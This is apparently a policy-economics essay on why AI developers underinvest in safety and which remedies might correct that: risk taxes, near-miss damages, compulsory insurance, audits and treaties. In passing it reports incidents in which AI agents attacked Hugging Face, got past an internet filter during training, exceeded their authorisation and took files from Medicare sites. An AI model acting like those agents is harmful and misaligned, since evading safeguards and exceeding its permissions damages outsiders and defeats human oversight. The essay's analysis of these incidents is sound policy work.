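| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D− | F | D+ |
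| Z.ai | D− | C− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | C− | F | D |
| xAI | F | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D− |

"Current harms" includes privacy, performance on safety benchmarks and the response to serious incidents, all of which customers can partly observe. "Existential safety" covers plans for controlling very advanced AI, monitoring of models inside the company, and technical safety research. Seven developers did better on current harms, and the other two failed both. On the American grade-point scale, where a C is 2 and a D is 1, the averages are 1.3 for current harms and 0.4 for existential safety.

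This is what we would expect if companies concentrated on safety that customers notice. But the grades measure results against a fixed standard, and existential safety may be harder. Nobody yet knows how to control a model much more capable than people, so a developer could spend heavily on it and still get a D. The current-harms category also only loosely matches what customers want, since it includes watermarks on AI-generated content and military uses of AI.

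Information sharing fits the prediction less well, because it has the highest average of the three, at 1.6, even though most of its benefit goes to outsiders. Some of this information is embarrassing to the companies that publish it. Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and occasionally Google have revealed things that were alarming, enlightening or both.

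But publishing a report costs far less than delaying a model, and governments increasingly require such reports. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law on frontier AI and keeps a separate one as its real policy. He worries that developers could meet a legal requirement for risk reports without revealing much.

### Promises that depend on rivals

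Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These frameworks describe the precautions a company will take as its models become more dangerous, so they are a natural place to look for conditions about competitors.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

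OpenAI had added a similar condition in April 2025. Under its revised Preparedness Framework, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These commitments limit how far OpenAI can lower its requirements in response to a careless competitor, but the company itself judges whether it has kept them.

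The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the pledges conditional on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as voluntary safety rules beginning to erode before governments have replaced them with anything durable.

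At about the same time, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. None of the three offered to pause first. According to the Future of Life Institute's description of their statements, developers in several countries, including the United States and China, would all have to stop at once, on identical terms that others could verify.

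A selfish company would make promises like these, but a company that cared about everyone might too, because the world may be no safer if a cautious developer stops and a careless one takes its place. That risk justifies some conditions, but probably not a refusal to do anything alone. In Gan's model, a developer that slows down alone still achieves 27 per cent of the risk reduction that a common rule would.

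### What Anthropic did alone and what it wanted from everyone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that AI capabilities were advancing faster than the work needed to make them safe. He said he had changed his mind about the urgency because AI models had begun to speed up the development of their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over large numbers of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

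He thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could have learned little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of 2023. Present models are capable enough to study, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies and governments in democratic countries agree on standards and limits on pace, and that those governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The first was the only step Anthropic promised to take without waiting for others.

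Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI soon promised to admit evaluators too. Leaders of the other American developers also expressed support for slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh mention a related open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of AI. Like most of Amodei's plan, the letter called for governments to make restraint possible, not for any one company to slow down.

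Amodei did not want companies to wait for legislation, however. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that they "can and should voluntarily work together" on standards in the meantime, because passing laws takes time. At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for a law and described what Anthropic had begun to do voluntarily. Comparing the two gives an unusually clear test of whether a developer prefers common rules:

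| | Anthropic's own action | Amodei's proposal for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Has begun working with them | The law should require them |
| Wait before a new model helps to improve its successors | 14 days, as a trial | 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend |
| Slower development | Delayed training of one model by at least six weeks | No training or deployment above certain levels of capability without matching safety |

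Amodei thinks the industry should wait at least 60 days, but Anthropic is trying less than a quarter of that on its own. The competition account predicts this gap, though a shorter trial might also be a sensible way to learn how such a rule works. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presents the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

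Evaluators may also receive less access than promised. Mowshowitz says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them the full access an employee has, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers would benefit from revealing their progress to one another, but a company can lose trade secrets that way too.

Evidence on whether AI developers want binding rules is mixed. The Future of Life Institute found that the positions of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI on legislation did not match their leaders' reassuring public statements about safety, which counts against the idea that developers generally want such rules. They may want only rules that burden their rivals at least as much as themselves.

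### Pauses, delays and a shelved release

Some of the developers' actions in 2026 were expensive enough that a simple profit motive doesn't readily explain them. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

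In September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter that restricted its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

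These pauses came after OpenAI lost control of agents that allegedly attacked its own infrastructure and other people's. An agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, because it might delete a customer's files or spend money without permission. Shelving the release was therefore partly the kind of safety work that customers pay for.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way, because Amodei says it was a precaution, not a response to an incident. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the company moved the start of training from November to January and will wait longer if its safety work hasn't made enough progress by then. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and restricted its own use of another.

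Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical employees into safety and related work, mainly from teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. A hundred people are about 2 per cent of its employees. The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. That may be a large improvement, but we can't judge from the number alone how serious the problems were or why nobody had fixed them earlier.

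Gan's baseline gives a rough estimate of what the delay could have cost. A six-week delay would lower a developer's value by about 0.35 per cent because profits arrive later, and by a further 3.5 per cent or so because the developer is less likely to lead the market. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, these losses come to about $5 billion and $52 billion. Shareholders would break even only if the delay reduced the chance of losing everything by almost 4 percentage points.

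Investors evidently didn't expect a loss that large, since Anthropic's shares rose after the announcement. They may already have known about the delay, because the October prospectus disclosed that Anthropic had put off training a powerful model over security concerns. A later start to training also needn't delay the finished product by six weeks. Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic had announced two improved models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, so it had new products to sell in the meantime.

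Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asks whether any other company will also delay a model. The larger estimate of the cost of the delay applies only if none does.

A clearer case of lost revenue is Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company gave up the contract over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The institute's reviewers still criticised Anthropic's other military work, and Amodei conceded that he did not know how the model had been used in one deadly strike.

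### Customers, employees and owners who value safety

A company can supply a public good without losing money if its customers are willing to pay for it. In *Retailing Public Goods* (2007), the economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak study firms that combine a public good with an ordinary product, such as a coffee company that protects forests and charges more for its coffee. They find that competing firms provide as much of the public good as voluntary donations would have funded. This is usually less than Samuelson's rule requires, because customers can free ride on one another.

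Suppose that a new safeguard costs $10 million and that 1,000 business customers each value it at $20,000. Together they would gain $20 million, so each should be willing to pay an extra $10,000. But suppose also that the developer spends whatever it collects, and that protection rises in proportion to spending. A customer that moves to a cheaper rival then saves $10,000 and loses only $20 worth of protection. Most would leave unless they cared about other people's safety or wanted to be seen buying from a responsible company.

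Employees may influence developers more. Besley and Ghatak argued in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005) that an organisation can pay less for the same effort if its staff believe in its mission. If 5,000 employees each accepted $20,000 a year less to work for a developer they considered careful, the company could spend $100 million a year on safety at no cost to its shareholders. Nottingham suggests that fewer than 100 people have the skill to lead the research needed for superintelligence, and that many of them want more than money. Losing a few of them could cost a developer far more than $100 million.

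Amodei describes the same influence as part of a "Race to the Top". When candidates join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few candidates have done this. This would give a developer credit for some of the benefit it creates and spread safety work that rivals might otherwise ignore.

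OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators fits this description, but four leading companies have weakened their pause pledges, which looks more like a race in the opposite direction. Mowshowitz also points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to exaggerate how much its practices matter to them. A more serious problem, which Amodei acknowledges, is that Anthropic has more influence on other developers to improve when it leads the market, but its lead also speeds up the whole field.

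Owners can want safety too. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) that a company should do what its shareholders want, even if that lowers its share price. Their argument is strongest when the company can prevent a harm more cheaply than its shareholders could repair it afterwards. If a developer can spend $1 million to stop its agents from doing $3 million of damage to strangers, a shareholder who cares about those strangers should want it to spend the money, because the same $1 million paid out as a dividend and given to the victims would cover only a third of the damage.

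If a university could do a company's published research equally well, shareholders lose nothing by taking the money as profit and donating it themselves. Hart and Zingales's argument therefore supports safeguards on a company's own models more than general safety research.

Hart and Zingales also describe how a takeover can end a company's commitment to safety. A buyer who cares only about profit can offer shareholders a little more than the current share price. Each small shareholder has almost no effect on whether the takeover succeeds, so even those who value safety may accept. The buyer can then drop the expensive precautions and keep the savings.

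### Companies with a public purpose

Developers have tried to protect their missions through unusual forms of ownership. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and so is OpenAI's main business. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. This duty allows directors to spend money on other people's safety but doesn't specify an amount. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it, so a stranger harmed by an AI agent can't.

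A reader who replied to Nottingham doubted that the legal form makes much difference in practice. The reader argued that AI companies need so much money for computing power that they have a strong reason to keep investors happy, whatever public purpose they have adopted.

A non-profit foundation appoints the board of OpenAI's business, so in principle it can put safety ahead of profit. But the foundation also funds its charitable work from a large stake in the company. It may still choose a delay that lowers OpenAI's value, but it would then have less to spend on curing disease.

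Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members don't depend on the company's profits. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust for now. It would take control once enough founders had left. Even then, he thinks it looks more like a body for ordinary good governance than one for AI safety.

The founders' own values therefore matter a lot. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the seven founders share control of 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and that any four can decide an ordinary issue. Their single voting share should also block the kind of takeover Hart and Zingales describe. A founder can sell or give away 98 per cent of the stock they own at the listing and still keep this vote, and all seven have made non-binding pledges to give away 80 per cent.

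Giving up shares would make the founders less sensitive to the cost of safety. In the earlier example, founders who owned a tenth of the company would approve spending up to $2.2 billion to reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If they gave away 80 per cent of their shares and no longer counted the value of those shares, they would approve up to $5 billion, and at the 98 per cent limit about $36 billion. But they would be just as free to spend other shareholders' money on something less useful, or to take risks those shareholders disliked.

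### Other explanations for the same behaviour

Critics have suggested less generous reasons for the developers' caution, one of which is reputation. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his September essay. Alberto accepts Amodei's worries as sincere but notes that some readers took the essay for marketing. The delay fits this explanation less well, since Amodei announced it after the shares had been listed. But a listed company still wants a good reputation, and Amodei says Anthropic's helps it hire.

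The threat of government action could also make caution profitable. Days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI later faced similar restrictions, as well as lawsuits over its agents. A company may lose less from a voluntary six-week delay than from a suspension whose length the government decides.

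Amodei has asked for a lot of regulation, however, which would be odd if Anthropic only wanted to avoid it. He wants regulators to be able to block training as well as releases, and he opposes using a new law to protect companies from claims for damages. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes his plan as more detailed and explicit than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. The plan would still let Anthropic continue its business. The article also quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

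Anthropic has a stronger and more direct commercial reason to delay for security than for alignment. The delay was partly to protect its models from theft, and rivals already seem eager to copy its work. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint thinks these customers probably include other developers training their models on Claude's answers.

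The market leader may also want everyone to slow down because it would then keep its lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but observes that Anthropic is winning the race. Fudenberg and Koh mention similar warnings that government intervention could protect established companies and their profits.

But Elon Musk also supported slowing down, and his company xAI would gain nothing from a rule that kept it behind. Amodei's proposals would exempt smaller companies, and Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a similar rule for all companies would restrict the leader first. However, a company that catches up would face the new requirements just as it became a serious competitor.

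Most of these motives could operate at once, and any of them could explain a delay of only six weeks. Longer or less popular restraint would be more informative. If Anthropic finds in January that its safety work isn't ready, and its rivals have released better models in the meantime, a second delay would hurt its business much more than the first did.

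## Remedies for firms and why they depend on governments

A government can tax a company, fine it or forbid it to release a product. Nobody has such power over governments, which can restrain one another only through treaties that each is free to refuse. A developer's neglect of outsiders is therefore easier to correct in principle than a state's, but only if the developer's own government is willing to correct it.

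No single remedy would be enough. A developer that paid for all the harm it caused might still neglect safety research that its rivals could copy, and developers that stopped racing one another might still ignore harm to people outside the industry.

### A tax on risk

Economists usually propose taxing a harmful externality by the amount of the harm, an idea they trace to Pigou. Suppose training a model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $500 billion disaster. The expected harm is $500 million, and a tax of that amount would make the developer take it into account. The developer would pay in advance, so it couldn't escape the charge by going bankrupt after a disaster.

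The weak point is the 1 in 1,000, which nobody can observe. A tax authority could instead charge for something it can measure, such as the computing power used in training. The earlier example of a precaution that costs $1 billion and halves an expected harm of $5 billion illustrates the drawback:

| Billions of dollars | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the precaution | 0 | 1 |
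| Tax on risk | 5 | 2.5 |
| Total under a tax on risk | 5 | 3.5 |
| Tax on computing power | 5 | 5 |
| Total under a tax on computing power | 5 | 6 |

The developer saves $1.5 billion by taking the precaution under a tax on risk, but loses $1 billion by taking it under a tax on computing power. Trout has a similar objection to the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. He thinks such funds make sense only alongside strict regulation.

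Even when an insurer can't judge how careful a company is, it can base premiums on the scale of the company's operations. Trout argues that such a crude charge could still discourage companies from training so many large models.

The tax on extinction risk quickly becomes too large to pay. At $10 million a life, the tax on a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction would be $3.4 billion counting only American lives, or $82 billion counting everyone's. For a one-in-a-thousand chance, it would be $3.4 trillion counting only Americans, well over twice OpenAI's valuation. A tax that large is effectively a ban, so a regulator might as well set a maximum acceptable risk.

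A tax would also have to offset the advantage of arriving first. Under Gan's formulas, three competing developers would choose the pace set by the common rule if each had to pay about 2.7 per cent of its value for every month it sped up its arrival. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is about $40 billion for each month gained. The tax authority would also have to know how much time each research project saved.

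### Damages for near misses

Courts measure harm after an accident has happened, so they don't need to predict the accident. But a company can't pay for harm beyond its assets, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Some accidents do limited damage but show that a developer risked a disaster too large to insure. Weil would have courts add punitive damages in these cases to reflect the larger risk.

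Suppose one in every 1,000 failures of a certain kind causes a $500 billion disaster, and the other 999 are near misses that each do $10 million of damage. A developer with $100 billion would leave $400 billion of the disaster's damage unpaid, or about $400 million for each near miss. If it paid $410 million after every near miss, it would have as much reason to prevent these failures as a company that could pay for the whole disaster.

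The attack on Hugging Face looks like the kind of accident Weil has in mind, since Amodei fears that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But a court would have to estimate how often such an attack would cause that much damage. The right amount to add to the damages is $40 million if the answer is one time in 10,000, and about $4 billion if it is one in 100. The court would therefore still need the estimate that makes a risk tax difficult, although it would have a real accident to study.

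American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a condition that Weil would remove. The Supreme Court also indicated in 2003 that the Constitution rarely permits punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. The punitive damages in the example are 40 times the compensation.

Large damages would also give developers a stronger reason to hide near misses, so the proposal needs a reliable system for reporting them. The proposal also can't deter a disaster that happens without smaller accidents first.

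In the European Union, a revised product liability directive covers products, including software and AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A court can presume the defect or the causal link when the technology makes it too difficult to prove. Only individuals can claim compensation, which covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so a company like Hugging Face couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of an attack. The European Commission abandoned a separate directive on AI liability in 2025.

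Developers disagree about how much liability they should bear. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, to shield developers from liability for certain disasters, such as those that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people. A developer would qualify if it had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill, and Amodei later took the similar view that a federal law should not protect companies from claims for damages. A shield like this would mainly weaken liability for large disasters, which customers give developers the least reason to prevent.

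### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can make accidents more likely because an insured company has less to lose, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance still reduces harm if the insurer does enough to prevent losses, for example by inspecting its customers, refusing to cover careless ones and charging careful ones less.

Studies of pollution insurance suggest that its effect on how careful companies are depends on the size of the risk. Trout reports that cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to have made companies less careful, or at best helped slightly. Cover for catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from waste storage tanks, seems to have made them more careful.

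He therefore proposes a narrow requirement with these features:

- It applies only to the few developers at the frontier, and only to specified catastrophic risks.
- Each developer must have about $2 billion of cover or more, without the usual exclusions for events such as failures of critical infrastructure.
- A developer can't buy the cover from its own insurance subsidiary, since the parent company would still bear the risk.
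- The insurer must have a high rating for financial strength.

Trout expects much less from a rule requiring many companies to carry about $100 million of insurance for all kinds of accidents. Insurers would compete for the business, exclude catastrophes if they could, and wait for claims before working out what to charge.

The narrow version has the opposite problem, in that insurers may be unwilling to sell the cover. From conversations with insurers, Trout concludes that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover at a yearly price of 6 to 10 per cent of the maximum payout. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. In response, governments could encourage developers to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make existing insurers cover the risk jointly if the developers refuse.

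A mutual could also pay for safety research that benefits every member. In the opening example, three developers each did better by leaving the others to pay for a filtering method. A mutual could collect a third of the cost from each through premiums. It would have no competitors to copy its methods or take away members it had made safer. Developers could also lend it engineers, as nuclear companies lend theirs to a similar body.

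One insurer does this kind of work in the nuclear industry. American Nuclear Insurers, which is not a mutual, employs nuclear engineers to inspect power stations and adjusts its premiums based on what they find.

Insurance works less well for the largest AI disasters. If a disaster would cost the world $500 billion but the insurer would pay out only $2 billion, a precaution that cuts the chance of the disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent saves the insurer just $10 million on average. The insurer couldn't profitably offer a discount large enough to cover a $1 billion precaution. It could make the precaution a condition of cover, and might do so to avoid its own bankruptcy. Trout also suspects that, beyond some level of damages, higher limits would not lead to much more care.

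AI insurance is also difficult to price. Trout finds that insurers have coped fairly well with known dangers, such as nuclear accidents, even with few past cases to learn from. But they lost heavily on dangers they hadn't thought of, including the 11 September 2001 attacks and the long business closures during COVID-19. He suggests requiring AI insurers to search systematically for new threats.

An insurer can also reduce its losses without reducing harm, by helping its customers avoid blame. Under a negligence rule, courts tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers all the leading developers has a reason to keep the industry's standards low. Trout therefore thinks compulsory insurance would work better with strict liability.

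### Safety standards and audits

A regulator can require a precaution without putting a price on the risk or waiting for an accident. In the United States, the laws that do this for frontier developers come from the states. Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, legislators modelled much of it on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act:

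| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Time allowed to report a serious safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that the audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by the technology reseller Carahsoft, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

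These laws matter outside the three states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that they cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in effect means every major developer in the world. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a national standard in practice.

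The laws mainly help outsiders find out what developers are doing. Developers still write their own safety frameworks, so a company can pass an audit by following a weak one. The penalties are also small. At the discount rate in Gan's model, a company worth $1.5 trillion loses $3 million from about 35 minutes of delay, even if no rival takes its customers. A damaging audit report would probably worry the company more than the fine. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois act, so victims can't sue under it.

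The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand information, test models itself, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, with annual revenue of about $40 billion, the largest possible fine would be about $1.2 billion, or 400 times the maximum Illinois penalty for a repeated violation.

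The level of a standard also matters. A slightly weak one can backfire, as in the model by Laufer and colleagues. Tsoy warns that a strict minimum raises investment in safety but lowers profits, which could slow the adoption of AI or drive the model's provider out of the market. Whether that is a loss depends on how much harm the abandoned product would have done.

### The White House accord and the problem of speed

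On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company promised four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
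2. An internal team that checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, although its text mentions that governments might later make these steps law. It doesn't require companies to publish the audit results, and it sets no limit on how fast they develop AI.

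To estimate how much such audits could achieve, Gan supposes that they lead every developer to use more of its computing power for safety research:

| Share used for safety | Share that competing developers use for capability research | Chance of catastrophe with competition | Chance of catastrophe under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

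Five times as much safety research lowers the risk from 75 to 53.6 per cent. The risk would fall further if developers didn't respond by speeding up. With more safety research, another month of delay removes less risk, while the prize for arriving first is unchanged. Developers therefore go faster until a month of delay is again worth the 8.3 per cent that each of them demands, or until they run out of computing power.

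However, most of the remaining risk comes from the pace at which developers were already racing, which the accord does not limit. Gan's other results imply that a 25 per cent safety share would lower the risk to about 46 per cent if developers kept capability research at 50 per cent. The extra speed adds about 8 points.

Even the 8 points may be too many. The developers in the model use 25 per cent of their computing power for safety and 75 per cent for capability research, which leaves none for their customers. They can do this because Gan omits the revenue they would earn in the meantime. Real developers need that revenue and probably couldn't speed up so much.

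A fall of 21 points would be remarkable for a voluntary agreement that doesn't require anyone to spend more on safety. Gan's model can't show whether the accord's audits would increase that spending. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding, but each developer would still choose its own speed.

### Public money for research

Governments can pay for safety research that companies have little reason to fund. In the earlier comparison of two projects, a developer would lose 8 by proving that a new design was safe, so a grant of slightly more than 8 would persuade it to do the work. The same grant for better supervision of a commercial model would be wasted, because the developer would do that work anyway. Public money therefore does the most good when it funds research that is far from commercial use.

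Competing developers would offset some of the benefit of public research by going faster, as they do in Gan's model when they spend more on safety themselves. Suppose public research made their safety work 25 per cent more productive. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if their pace didn't change. But developers would raise capability research from 50 to 61 per cent of their computing power, so the chance would fall only to 66 per cent. If safety work became twice as productive, the chance would fall to 32 per cent at an unchanged pace, but only to 44 per cent after developers sped up.

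Public funds are still small compared with the companies' budgets. The Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute launched with several partners in 2025, began with about £15 million. By the earlier rough estimate, Anthropic may have spent many times that amount on safety research in the first half of 2026. Public researchers also need permission from the companies to study the most advanced models in detail, unless a law gives them access.

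Countries can avoid paying for the same research twice by specialising. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh describes a network of government AI safety institutes whose members include Australia, Kenya, Singapore, the European Union and the United States. He suggests that a country of Australia's size choose one area and do it very well. Specialisation suits research that depends on the best single effort, but each government can use the others' results while contributing little itself.

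### Agreements among developers and antitrust law

Competing developers could agree among themselves to slow down, which would remove the advantage of arriving first without anyone having to calculate a tax. But each would gain by breaking an informal promise, so they would need a contract that a court would enforce, and antitrust law might prevent that.

American antitrust law forbids competitors to fix prices or restrict output by agreement, and a concern for safety is not necessarily a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a professional engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. Courts are more lenient towards joint research and setting technical standards, where they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. A shared method for testing models would probably fall into this group, but an agreement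 to postpone new models looks much more like a restriction on output.

Gan points out that slower capability research leaves more computing power for existing customers, although they wait longer for better models. He thinks his results support treating an agreement on research pace differently from an agreement on prices, but says they don't prove that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. He notes that even the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns.

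Regulators have reason to be suspicious when competitors set safety standards together. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. AI developers that met to agree on a safety standard could likewise agree not to exceed it.

A legislature could solve the legal problem by imposing the limit itself, or by exempting an agreement that a regulator supervises. Either would also let the government consider the interests of people outside the industry. Developers bargaining among themselves would choose the most profitable pace for themselves.

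### What a national government leaves out

A government that corrects its developers' incentives makes them take into account the harm to its own citizens, which greatly increases their reason to invest in safety. By the earlier estimates, lowering the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1.4 billion to a developer's owners as investors, but $3.4 trillion to Americans now alive.

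Few AI safety measures would cost that much. If a danger threatens everyone, a government that cared only about its present citizens would still have reason to impose most of the rules the rest of the world would want, and those rules would also protect future people. Shulman and Thornley reached the same conclusion about a much cheaper set of protections.

The argument is weaker when the harm falls mainly abroad. Suppose an American developer's experiments are worth 20 to Americans but do 5 of harm to them and 50 to foreigners. Americans would gain 15 if their government allowed the experiments, but the world as a whole would lose 35. The agent that took files from Australia's Medicare websites did a little harm of this kind. Australia can punish a foreign developer or threaten to exclude it, but it can't inspect the company's tests in California without American help. The European Union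 can threaten to exclude a developer from a much larger market.

When a government protects its present citizens from a danger, it can also protect future people incidentally, but they lose this protection when the danger develops slowly. If a rule would leave present citizens worse off by 10 units and prevent 1,000 units of harm that begins after they have all died, the government's only reason to impose it would be those citizens' concern for their descendants, since the rule would not serve their own interests.

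The American government has so far done much less than its citizens' interests seem to justify, at least if the risk is anywhere near 0.1 per cent. An order Trump signed in June 2026 asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days. Trump delayed signing the stricter version after industry objected, according to an adviser cited by PPC Land. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final order, according to Fortune (2026).

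Reviews under this order are voluntary. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked Trump to publish the framework that governs them. According to a summary by the policy database AGORA, the White House has also proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. In Congress, the discussion draft in *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) includes transparency requirements and independent verification. Federal law could therefore end up stronger or weaker than the Illinois act.

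Lobbying could explain this caution, since a few companies bear most of the cost of a rule while its benefits are spread over millions of voters. Officials may also believe that the risk is much smaller than 0.1 per cent, or that foreign developers would take advantage of American restraint. Neglect of foreigners and future people can't explain the caution, because the benefit to living Americans would alone justify stricter rules.

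Suppose a rule would lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points at a cost to Americans of $1 trillion. If foreign developers didn't respond, Americans would be $2.4 trillion better off. But if foreign developers sped up and added back 0.08 points, the benefit would fall to $680 billion, less than the rule's cost, and the government would do better without the rule. A foreign government could reach the same conclusion about its own developers, and neither would regulate.

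Rivals don't always cancel the benefit, though. Suppose one of Gan's three developers is American and the other two are in countries with no rules. If the United States imposed the common rule's pace on its own developer, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 per cent. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a fall of 0.04 percentage points would be worth as much to Americans as a $1.4 trillion company, so they would gain far more than they lost by acting alone, even if the company lost its lead.

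The answer changes if the danger is much smaller. If acting alone cut a 0.1 per cent risk by a quarter, that reduction would be worth about $850 billion to Americans, which is less than the value of the company they might lose. A government that also feared losing a military advantage would demand a greater reduction in risk.

A treaty would let each government restrain its developers without giving other countries an advantage. With no court to enforce it, the parties would have to inspect one another's data centres and be ready to resume the race if they found cheating, much like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Secret development would threaten the treaty for the same reason it threatens an agreement between companies.
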